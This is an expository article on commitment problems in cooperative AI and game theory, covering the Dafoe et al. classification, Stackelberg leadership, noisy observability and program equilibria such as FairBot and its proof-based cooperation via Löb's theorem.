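# Unilateral, Multilateral, Conditional and Unconditional Commitments in Cooperative AI

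## Commitment problems and the four kinds of solution

In game theory, a commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own later behaviour, usually to change what another agent will do. People, firms and governments commit themselves by signing contracts, putting down deposits or investing in projects they cannot easily abandon, and designers of AI agents can build similar restrictions into software. Agents often fail to cooperate on an arrangement they would all prefer, only because none can bind itself to keep its side. Social scientists call this failure a commitment problem.

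*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research field devoted to AI that helps people and machines cooperate. It listed commitment among the capabilities such AI would need, along with understanding other agents, communicating with them and building institutions. In one of its examples, a car wants to cross several busy lanes, and a second car would make room for it only if the first will keep moving and not stay in the gap. Governments face the same problem when they agree to share medical supplies and then, once a pandemic arrives, come under great pressure to keep them. Dafoe and colleagues sort the solutions into four kinds, by whether one agent can make the commitment alone and by whether the promised action depends on what others do or on events. They consider conditional commitments more powerful than unconditional ones but harder to construct.

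### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard illustration of a commitment problem. Two players, here called Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

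A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Column cooperates, Row's best response is to defect, for 3 instead of 2. If Column defects, Row's best response is also to defect, for 1 instead of 0. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for Column, and both defect. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2 instead of 1.

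Better information does not help. Both players already know every payoff, so Row can be unsure only about what Column will do. Suppose Row believes Column will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating then yields 2*p* on average, and defecting yields 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of *p*, so learning more about Column's intentions would not change Row's choice.

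This is why researchers separate commitment problems from information problems. Dafoe and colleagues cite a prominent argument that rational agents fail to cooperate only when they face at least one of these two problems. A disputed third cause is a prize that the parties cannot divide. Some scholars treat this as a commitment problem too, because parties who could bind themselves to a lottery over the prize would prefer it to a damaging fight. In practice, commitment and information problems often occur together, and a remedy for one can substitute for a remedy for the other.

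Cheap talk, which Farrell (1987) defined in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication", fails for a related reason, though it can be useful in other situations. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a worker who knows her own ability and a firm that must choose between a demanding job and an easy one for her. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, so the firm has good reason to believe her. Talk can also coordinate plans. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does worst of all. If one hunter announces "stag" and is believed, the other has a reason to hunt stag too, so the first does best by doing as announced.

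The same announcement fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma for two reasons. Row wants Column to cooperate whether or not Row intends to, so Row would promise cooperation in either case, and Column learns nothing from the promise. Even if Column believed the promise, its best response would be to defect. This argument holds for players who care only about the payoffs in the table. Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should.

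### Hard and soft devices

The players lack a commitment device, which compels a party to do what it committed to. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish between soft and hard devices. A soft device leaves every action available but changes the payoffs, for instance by penalizing non-compliance. A hard device removes actions altogether, as when an invading army burns its boats so that it cannot retreat.

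With the payoffs above, defection is always better by 1, so a soft device must impose a penalty of more than 1 to reverse the choice. Suppose Row deposits 1.5 with a third party and forfeits it by defecting. Defection then yields 1.5 against a cooperator and −0.5 against a defector, while cooperation still yields 2 and 0, so Row will cooperate. With a deposit of 0.5, Row would defect anyway and lose the deposit. The device changes the payoffs only of the player who made the deposit, so Column's stay the same.

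The economist Thomas Schelling worked through similar cases in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), sixty years before the Cooperative AI proposal. In one game he described, a self-imposed penalty has to exceed 2 to have any effect, and the player would avoid taking on a smaller one because it would only be a loss. He treated a firm commitment as the limiting case, in which the penalty is so large that the player would carry out the commitment in all circumstances. On this view, hard and soft devices lie on one scale, and his examples cover most of it. A driver who goes too fast to stop can only go on, while a shopkeeper who puts a plate-glass window in front of his wares has only increased the penalty he faces for backing down.

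"Hard" and "soft" have different meanings in the economics of self-control. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, call a device hard if it carries substantial penalties or rewards, usually money, and soft if its consequences are mainly psychological. A savings account whose holder forfeits interest after missing an instalment is hard, and a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft. Neither is hard by Dafoe and colleagues' definition, since the saver can still skip the payment. Bryan and colleagues also exclude devices with a strategic purpose. Their typical user is a runner who tries to change her own behaviour by agreeing to pay a friend $1,000 if she slows to a walk. In a commitment problem between agents, a player binds itself in order to change what someone else will do, so the other party has to know about the device and find it credible.

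Software agents can in principle use both methods. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) considers a game in which a traffic signal recommends an action to each of two drivers. An agent can commit to destroy something worth more than 1 if it departs from the recommendation, which is a soft device. It can instead rule out certain learning algorithms for itself, but it is unclear why it would give up one that earns more. Letting each car inspect the other's program does not fully solve the commitment problem either, because an owner might gain by modifying the car to misread the signal.

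### Two questions, four classes

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* classifies commitments by who must consent before they take effect and by whether the required action depends on anything. A commitment is unilateral if it needs only the consent of the party making it, and multilateral if it needs the consent of several parties. It is unconditional if the required action is the same whatever others do and whatever happens, and conditional if the action varies with events or with what others do or commit to. Any of the four classes can use either a hard or a soft commitment device.

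| | **Unilateral**: one party can put it into effect | **Multilateral**: several parties must consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional**: the required action is fixed | A large firm commits itself to a technical standard | Agents accept a joint plan that fixes one action for each |
| **Conditional**: the required action depends on others or on events | A machine is set to retaliate against any nuclear attack | Treaty members undertake to fight if another member comes under attack |

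The example of the firm and its technical standard comes from Dafoe and colleagues. They also give the example of a property development's "anchor tenant", a large occupant whose early commitment shifts the expectations of many others. The retaliating machine is the doomsday device from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which Bryan and colleagues mention as the sort of strategic commitment they exclude. Schelling suggested that a defence treaty between a strong nation and a weak one might best be understood as a way for the strong one to surrender "an embarrassing freedom of choice".

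The joint plan comes from *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), which uses much the same vocabulary for learning agents. In its mechanism, each agent first announces the action it proposes to take. All agents then see the full set of proposals, and each accepts or rejects it. If every agent accepts, all must act as they proposed, but if any agent rejects the set, each is free to choose any action.

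Their mechanism also shows a weakness in the classification, which is that "conditional" can refer to two different conditions. Zhu and colleagues describe the mechanism's results as multilateral commitments, and they also call the mechanism conditional because each agent is bound only if every other agent accepts. Both descriptions are accurate, but acceptance by the others determines only whether a commitment exists. Once it exists, each agent's action is fixed, so the plan belongs in the unconditional row of the table. If acceptance counted as a condition in the table's sense, almost every multilateral commitment would be conditional. The categories are also hard to separate because, as Dafoe and colleagues note, a set of unilateral conditional commitments can amount to a multilateral unconditional one.

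A multilateral commitment can be soft, meaning that a player can break it. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) models this kind of commitment. A player can ask its co-player to adopt a different technology, and it pays an arrangement cost to make the agreement reliable. The co-player can refuse, but if it accepts and then breaks the agreement, it must compensate the proposer. Some players are "fake committers", who accept in the hope of exploiting the proposer without suffering the consequences. Whether they succeed depends on the size of the compensation.

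### Schelling on threats and promises

Both questions go back to Schelling, who wrote about bargaining and nuclear deterrence. He observed that an ordinary commitment "fixes one's course of action", whereas a threat fixes a course of reaction to the other player. He also observed that committing to an action gives a player the advantage of moving first. A threat is a commitment to a strategy for moving second, so the player making it needs the other player to move first or to promise in advance how it will behave.

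To make a threat, in Schelling's sense, is to say that you will do something if a contingency arises, even though you would then prefer not to do it. If I threaten to blow us both up unless you close the window, you know that I won't do it unless I have somehow left myself no choice. A threat therefore needs a commitment to make it credible, and so does a promise whenever the person making it will later have an incentive to cheat. Schelling pointed out that a corporation's right to be sued, which looks like a burden, gives it the power to make promises, because nobody could safely lend to it otherwise.

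Schelling distinguished bilateral from unilateral promises, and conditional from unconditional ones, in one passage. He showed that a promise can be worth making even when nothing is given in return, although people generally think of a promise as half of a contract. He compared two games to show when this is so. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs in the table above, each lowered by 1. He argued that if the players in this game choose simultaneously, only a pair of promises can work. If they move in turn, a promise by the player who moves second is enough, but it has to be conditional. In the other game, a single unconditional promise is enough, because it lets the second player safely choose the action that benefits both. The timing matters because a player can reward cooperation only if it can observe or foresee it. Dafoe and colleagues say little about this when they state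 that one conditional commitment resolves the dilemma.

Later teaching on strategy has kept the distinction but changed some of the terms. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, treats threats and promises as conditional strategic moves. His ways of making them credible include reducing one's freedom of action and manipulating one's future payoffs, which correspond closely to hard and soft devices. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, uses "commitment" only for unconditional moves and calls conditional ones threats and promises. In Cooperative AI, all of these are called commitments.

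### What the 2020 paper claims, and how far it argues

Dafoe and colleagues devote only a few paragraphs to the four classes, and the support for their claims varies. They suggest that unilateral unconditional commitments may be the most accessible, since an agent needs only some means of shaping its own incentives or options. Perhaps the most common kind is an action that is hard to reverse. The claim about accessibility is persuasive and follows almost directly from the definitions, since no other party has to agree and nobody has to establish whether a condition has been met.

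Unilateral conditional commitments, they write, are "typically much harder to construct", "probably because they require binding oneself to a more ...". They give no example of a failed attempt and no measure of difficulty. Schelling gave more definite reasons. The condition has to attach to something that people can see. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot check how the seller voted, and may have to pay according to who wins the election instead. He also warned that any loophole visible to the threatened party makes a threat less credible, so the threat's terms must leave little to judgement.

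According to Zhu and colleagues, the problem with conditional commitments is partly mathematical. An unconditional unilateral commitment can be written as a subset of the agent's own actions, from which the agent promises to choose. A conditional one is a rule that takes the other agents' commitments as its input. If those are conditional too, the rules refer to each other, and the set of possible commitments is recursive and potentially infinite. Conditional commitment schemes also require agents to disclose their commitment strategies or even their source code, which may be impractical.

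*Conditional Recall* (2025) adds more institutional obstacles. Contracts are incomplete and costly to enforce, and reputation works only with accurate monitoring and patient players. Reading another agent's code is of limited use if part of it is hidden or its owner can change it afterwards. Most of these obstacles also affect unconditional promises, which also need enforcement. But a conditional promise also requires someone to verify whether the event that triggers the required action has occurred. This supports the claim that conditional commitments are harder, although "much harder" remains unproven.

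The claim that conditional commitments "can be much more powerful" rests on one example. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does gives that player a reason to cooperate, while an unconditional commitment, according to Dafoe and colleagues, does not. This example doesn't show how many other games work the same way. It also doesn't show that the extra power always serves cooperation, since the same precision that supports a promise also supports a threat.

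Dafoe and colleagues discuss multilateral commitments in the least depth. Their main example is legal contracts, and they give no count to support their statement that most conditional commitment devices in society "may be" multilateral. They also treat multilateral commitments as one group, without comparing agreements that fix each party's action with agreements whose terms vary with events. This leaves open whether a condition adds as much power, or as much difficulty, once several parties have consented.

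These claims need different kinds of evidence. Theorems can establish which outcomes each class of commitment makes possible, but they usually assume that every player believes the commitment and that nobody can break it. Experiments with people and AI agents test whether players use commitment devices and whether the devices make them cooperate more. Neither method is well suited to testing how hard it is to construct a conditional commitment, because theorists assume the device exists and experimenters normally supply it. The claim about that difficulty, and the guess that most conditional devices are multilateral, have to be checked against devices and pledges in actual use. The relevant evidence is who had to agree to them, what they made conditional and on what, and whether the parties kept to them once that became burdensome.

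## What theory shows about one party binding itself without conditions

Once a player has visibly bound itself to an action, the other player can choose its best response without having to guess. Economists call this Stackelberg leadership, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934. The player who commits is the leader, and the one who responds is the follower. The leader picks the action that gives it the best outcome, given how the follower will respond. A commitment to cooperate therefore produces mutual cooperation only if the follower's best response is to cooperate too.

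In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional commitment to cooperate doesn't secure cooperation. If Row commits to cooperate, Column still defects, which leaves Row with 0 instead of 1. Randomizing doesn't help either. If Row commits to cooperate with probability *q*, Column still gains 1 by defecting, so Row earns 1 − *q* on average and does best with *q* = 0. Dafoe and colleagues are right on this point, and the argument applies to every game in which the follower prefers to defect whatever the leader does.

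An unconditional commitment fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it can remove only the committing player's temptation to defect, not the other player's. *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022) discusses a version of the game with one payoff changed, so that Column gets 0 instead of 3 for defecting against a cooperator. Row still does better by defecting whatever Column does, so mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium. But if Row gives up the option to defect, Column's best response is to cooperate, which gives Column 2 instead of 0 and gives Row 2 as well.

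### The stag hunt and the trust game

In this version of the Stag Hunt, a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A hunter who thinks the other will choose stag with probability *p* expects 4*p* from stag and 3 from hare, so he will choose stag only if he is more than 75% confident that the other will too. Two hunters who would both prefer the stag can therefore easily end up with hares. If one of them commits to stag, the other can get 4 by joining him or 3 by hunting hare, so he joins. Either hunter can commit first, provided that the other can see the commitment.

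The anchor tenant works in much the same way, but with many followers. Suppose each small shop earns 4 in a new development if enough customers come, 0 if they don't, and 3 by staying where it is. One small shop signing a lease hardly changes the others' chances of earning 4. If a department store that can draw enough customers by itself signs, the small shops are nearly certain to earn 4 by moving, so they follow. This explains why, according to Dafoe and colleagues, such commitments are more common where there is a large or salient first mover. They also point out that agents who move in sequence are less likely to make mismatched choices than agents who choose at the same time.

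The trust game is harder because one player is tempted to keep the money. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language-model agents, uses a version in which Player 1 has already entrusted $1 to Player 2 and must decide whether to entrust another $4. Player 2's business quadruples whatever money it holds. Player 2 chooses whether to share the returns equally or keep them, without seeing Player 1's decision.

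| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 invests the $4** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Player 1 holds it back** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Whatever Player 1 does, Player 2 does better by keeping the returns. Player 1 can foresee this and holds the money back, so each gets 4. If Player 2 commits to sharing, Player 1 gets 10 by investing and 6 by holding back, so it invests and each gets 10. Player 2 gives up the chance of 20, but without the commitment Player 1 would not have invested anyway. Schelling's example of a corporation that can borrow because its lenders can sue it is in Player 2's position. Player 1 cannot bring about this result by committing first, because if it commits to investing, Player 2 keeps everything.

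Under the payoffs Tewolde and colleagues use, Stackelberg leadership can resolve their trust game if Player 2 leads. They list it among the mechanisms that cannot resolve any of their four games, reasoning that defection remains the dominant action. That is correct for their Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods game.

### When the leader gains at the follower's expense

Committing first can also benefit a party without any cooperation. Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If A produces *q*, B's best response is (12 − *q*)/2. If they choose output at the same time (Cournot competition), each produces 4. If A can commit first, it does best by producing 6.

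| | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once (Cournot) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| A commits to 6 (Stackelberg) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| A commits to 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 |
| Both are bound to 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

Committing to an output of 6 raises A's profit by 2 and lowers B's by 7. Buyers benefit from the lower price, but the firms' combined profit falls from 32 to 27. The cooperative outcome for the firms is to produce 3 each. A cannot reach it alone, because if A commits to 3, B's best response is to expand to 4.5, and A then earns less than under Cournot competition.

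A large firm's commitment to a technical standard can have both effects at once. Suppose that two firms earn nothing if their products are incompatible, but if they share a standard, the firm that designed it earns 3 and the other earns 2. If one firm commits to its own standard first, the other adopts it, and both benefit, but the leader gets the larger share. Each firm would therefore like to commit first, and if both try, they can end up with incompatible products.

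### Committing to a randomized strategy

A goalkeeper who commits to diving left will concede a goal on the right. In games like this a leader loses by committing to a single action, but it can commit to probabilities instead. It then does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, because it can always commit to its own equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium reply is still a best response. (This assumes that a follower who is indifferent chooses what the leader prefers.)

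Sometimes randomizing helps both players. In the Traveler's Dilemma, another of the games in *CoopEval*, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Each seller does better by undercutting the other by $1, so both end up naming $2 and earning $2. A seller who commits first to a fixed price gains nothing. If it names $5, the other seller names $4, and the first still earns $2.

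Suppose the leader commits to naming $2, $4 or $5 with probability one third each. The follower earns 10/3 on average by naming $2, $3 or $4, and only 7/3 by naming $5. If the follower names $4, the leader also earns 10/3 on average, so both improve on 2. The leader can break the tie in favor of $4 by making $5 slightly more likely. Both still earn less than the 5 each they could get by both naming $5.

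Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the best strategy to commit to in any two-player game with finitely many actions. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the leader plays action *i*, and let *L*(*i*, *j*) and *F*(*i*, *j*) be the leader's and follower's payoffs when the follower plays *j*. For each follower action *j*, the method solves this problem:

- maximize Σᵢ *pᵢ* *L*(*i*, *j*)
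- subject to Σᵢ *pᵢ* *F*(*i*, *j*) ≥ Σᵢ *pᵢ* *F*(*i*, *k*) for every other follower action *k*
- with every *pᵢ* ≥ 0 and Σᵢ *pᵢ* = 1.

The constraint in the second line makes *j* a best response. Every expression is linear in the probabilities, so each problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The leader compares the solutions and uses the one that gives it the highest payoff. The Traveler's Dilemma requires four linear programs. The one for $4 gives 10/3, those for $2 and $3 give 2, and the one for $5 has no solution because $5 is never a best response.

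In a two-player game, the leader can compute its best commitment in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. Nobody knows a polynomial method for finding even one Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, and finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method would also solve a large class of problems that researchers believe are intractable. The power to commit therefore makes the calculation easier with two players. But finding the best commitment is also NP-hard when there are three players or when the leader is unsure of the follower's payoffs.

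How much a leader gains from commitment depends on the game. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) studies the extreme cases and the average over randomly drawn games, and separates the gain from committing at all from the further gain from randomizing. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer) argues that commitment to a randomized strategy deserves study in its own right, although one could model the choice of probabilities as an ordinary first move in a larger game where the leader has infinitely many moves. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends the computational work to leaders who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome, which makes the commitment conditional.

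A randomized commitment is harder to make credible than a fixed one. A follower who sees the leader name $5 once cannot tell whether the leader chose it with probability one third or with certainty. To find out, the follower has to inspect the randomizing device or watch many rounds.

### Giving up some actions and keeping others

Stackelberg's model assumes that one player moves first. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) drops this assumption. In its model, all players simultaneously choose which of their strategies to keep, then play the game that remains. A player can keep all its strategies, rule out one, or keep only one. Zhu and colleagues note that such restrictions can lead to better equilibria when one player rules out a threat and so encourages others to cooperate.

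This method also fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who has kept the option to defect will use it, so mutual cooperation requires both players to give it up. But if Column gives it up, Row does better by keeping it and defecting, which earns 3. Giving it up in turn doesn't help, because the second player can still exploit the first.

Renou obtains efficient outcomes in finitely repeated games, including Prisoner's Dilemmas, but strategies in these games can depend on earlier rounds. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and Row binds itself to cooperate until Column defects, and to defect from then on. Column's best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which gives Row 18 and Column 21, compared with 10 each if both always defect. Row restricts only its own strategies, but its commitment is conditional in Dafoe and colleagues' terms because its later actions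 depend on Column's. Renou's result is therefore better evidence for the power of conditional commitments than of unconditional ones.

Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, study two-player games in which actions lie on a continuous scale, such as outputs or tax rates, and each player can commit to staying within a range. A firm does this when it fixes its capacity, and a candidate does it by promising not to raise taxes by more than a certain percentage. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game remains attainable, since both players can commit to their equilibrium actions. Every leader-follower outcome is also attainable, because one player can fix its action while the other keeps all its options. Efficient outcomes, in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses, are almost always unattainable. In some games, however, restrictions can leave both players better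 off than they would be without commitments, and Bade and colleagues suggest that two countries could use them to moderate a race to the bottom in taxes without a court to enforce a treaty.

They also found that it makes no difference whether players restrict themselves all at once or step by step, but Ishii shows that this is not true of every game. In one of his examples, each player has five actions, *a* to *e*, and the only Nash equilibrium gives each a payoff of 1. A single round of restrictions can raise this to 2 each if the players do not randomize. Four rounds can raise it to 9 for Player 1 and 10 for Player 2. Player 1 first gives up *e*. Player 2 sees this and gives up *d* and *e*, Player 1 then gives up *c* and *d*, and Player 2 finally gives up everything but *a*. Each step removes a temptation that would have prevented the next. A single round cannot reach this outcome because,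 if Player 2 committed to *a*, Player 1 would keep *e* and get 10 instead of 9.

### When the other player cannot see clearly

All of these results assume that the follower sees exactly what the leader has done. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Suppose that in the duopoly above, firm B learns A's output through a report that is occasionally wrong, and that there is an equilibrium in which A produces 6 and B produces 3. B would be certain that A will produce 6, so it would treat a report of 4.5 as an error and still produce 3. But if B produces 3 regardless of the report, A does better by producing 4.5, which earns it 20.25 instead of 18. So this is not an equilibrium, and the only one left is the Cournot outcome, in which each firm produces 4.

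The same reasoning applies to the trust game. If Player 1 is certain that Player 2 has committed to sharing, it will dismiss any sign to the contrary, so Player 2 can keep the money. In the stag hunt, both players hunting stag was already an equilibrium, so it remains one under noise, but noise makes it possible again that both hunt hare.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on his restriction to equilibria in which nobody randomizes. His game always has another equilibrium, in which players randomize, and its outcome is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. The trust game has one too. If Player 1's information about Player 2 is wrong 1% of the time, then in this equilibrium Player 2 shares 99% of the time, and Player 1 invests always after a good report and about 37% of the time after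 a bad one. Because Player 2 sometimes keeps the money, bad reports are informative, so Player 1 has a reason to pay attention to them. On average Player 1 earns 9.90 and Player 2 earns 9.95, nearly as much as with perfect observation.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) also found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players in a laboratory experiment. The experiment used four versions of a game similar to his, each with a signal of different quality.

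*The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) raises a related objection that does not involve noise. If the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader's action, then in many standard games, including the Stackelberg duopoly, both players earn what they would if the action were hidden. The follower won't pay to check an action it is already sure of, and if the leader knows the follower won't check, it has no reason to keep to its commitment.

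The trust game again has an equilibrium that avoids most of the loss. If checking reduces Player 1's payoff by 0.1, Player 2 can share 97.5% of the time while Player 1 checks 62.5% of the time and otherwise invests without checking. Player 1 then earns 9.75 on average and Player 2 earns 10. But the game also has an equilibrium in which Player 1 never checks or invests and Player 2 never shares, so a commitment no longer guarantees cooperation when verifying it lowers the checker's payoff. An anchor tenant such as a department store largely avoids this problem because anyone can see the store being built.

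## What theory shows about one party binding itself to a condition

Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row binds itself to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates. Column then gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates, and each player gets 2. Renou's players could not reach this outcome in a single round, because they could give up actions but could not make an action depend on what the other player did.

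Row needs a device only for the promise to cooperate if Column cooperates, because it would defect against a defector anyway. A deposit of 1.5 is again enough, provided Row forfeits it only for defecting against a cooperator. If Row forfeited the deposit for any defection, Row would always cooperate, and Column would exploit this by defecting.

### What the result assumes

Column has to learn of the commitment before choosing, and has to believe it. Suppose Column thinks the commitment is real with probability *b*, and expects Row to defect if it isn't. Cooperating then gives Column 2*b* on average and defecting gives it 1, so Column cooperates only if *b* is more than ½.

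Row has to find out what Column does. If Row's information is correct with probability *r*, Column gets 2*r* on average by cooperating and *r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 2*r* by defecting, so Column cooperates only if *r* is more than ¾.

Both thresholds follow from Column's payoffs. Cooperating lowers Column's payoff by 1 whatever Row does, and Row's cooperation raises it by 2. Column therefore gains by cooperating if doing so raises the probability that Row cooperates by more than ½.

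Row also has to be able to respond to what it learns, which is easiest if it moves second, as in Schelling's version of the game. If neither player can wait, Row needs conclusive evidence in advance of what Column will do. If Column is a software agent, its program can provide that evidence. Much of the theory of conditional commitments is therefore about players who can read each other's programs.

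### When both players set conditions

Suppose Column makes the same commitment as Row, so that each must cooperate if and only if the other does. Both can cooperate without breaking their word, but both can also defect, so the two commitments do not determine an outcome. Some other pairs of commitments contradict each other. If Row must do whatever Column does, and Column must do the opposite of Row, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

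"I will if you will" is therefore incomplete without a procedure that turns the two conditions into actions. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, designed their model of conditional commitments to avoid this circularity. Computer scientists have mostly avoided it by treating each commitment as a program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs an action. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, assumes either that every program eventually stops or that a program that runs forever counts as defecting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program.

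Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, list this ability to act on another agent's source code among the ways AI agents may differ strategically from people. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use "program" more broadly to include company bylaws and national constitutions. But the theorems assume that a program's text fixes what it will do, and a constitution needs interpretation.

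### Comparing program texts

The simplest program of this kind cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Researchers call it CliqueBot. McAfee described such programs in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for the general idea in 2004. The circularity disappears because CliqueBot compares the two texts without running either. (A program can contain a complete description of itself, by a standard programming trick.)

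Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If Column submits anything else, Row's CliqueBot defects and Column gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Cooperation that depends on the two programs being identical is very fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that an irrelevant change to one program, such as an added comment, makes the other defect. Two groups of programmers who had the same idea but wrote it down differently would each get a payoff of 1. Either player can submit its program alone, but the two must settle on an exact text in advance, which in practice comes close to requiring a prior agreement.

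### Proving that the other player will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a mathematical proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, it is not obvious that either search can succeed, because a proof about Row's program seems to need a proof about Column's, which seems to need another proof about Row's, and so on.

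They cooperate nonetheless, because of a result in mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *A* be the statement that Row's program cooperates and *B* the statement that Column's does. The argument has four steps:

- Row's program cooperates if *B* is provable, and Column's cooperates if *A* is provable.
- If "*A* and *B*" were provable, each half would be provable too, so both searches would succeed and both programs would cooperate. Anyone can verify this by reading the two programs, so the proof system can establish that if "*A* and *B*" is provable, then it is true.
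- Löb's theorem holds that if a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", this is □(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.
- Taking *P* to be "*A* and *B*", the system can prove that both programs cooperate. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs do cooperate.

None of these steps requires the two programs to have the same text, so adding a comment to one makes no difference. If FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

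Barasz and colleagues put no limit on the length of the proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches with a length limit. His program, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof of at most *k* symbols that its opponent will cooperate. Two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues specified a concrete proof system for such programs and checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

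They also settled an open question about CupodBot, a program that sounds more generous and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. When it meets DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, whatever the value of *k*. This result relies on a symmetry between the two actions. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and it turns each of these programs into the other. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

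The same swap shows that two CupodBots defect against each other whenever *k* is large enough for two DupocBots to cooperate. A programmer can therefore reverse the outcome by stating the condition in a way that sounds nearly equivalent. "I will cooperate if I can show that you will" leads to mutual cooperation, while "I will cooperate unless I can show that you won't" leads to mutual defection.

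Proofs are also hard to obtain. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) remarks that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that no general procedure can decide how an arbitrary program will behave. FairBot defects when its search for a proof fails, so it loses an opportunity to cooperate with an opponent it cannot analyse but is not exposed to exploitation.

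### Simulating the other player

A program can also predict another program by running it. Two programs that always ran each other would never finish, since each simulation would start another. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

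Suppose Row submits this program, and Column's program cooperates with it with probability *q*. Row's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Column starts from the 1 it would get from mutual defection, gains 2 times the probability that Row cooperates, and loses 1 times the probability that it cooperates itself. Its average payoff is therefore

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*.

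If ε is less than ½, this rises with *q*, so Column does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. With ε = 0.1, always defecting gives Column only 1.2. If ε is more than ½, Column does best by defecting, because Row's program cooperates too often regardless of what Column does.

When both players submit this program, each run starts another with probability 1 − ε. The chain lasts more than *n* runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so it ends with probability 1. With ε = 0.1, the chain lasts ten runs on average, and only about one in 200 chains is longer than 50. The last run cooperates outright, the run that started it copies that action, and each earlier run does the same, so both programs cooperate.

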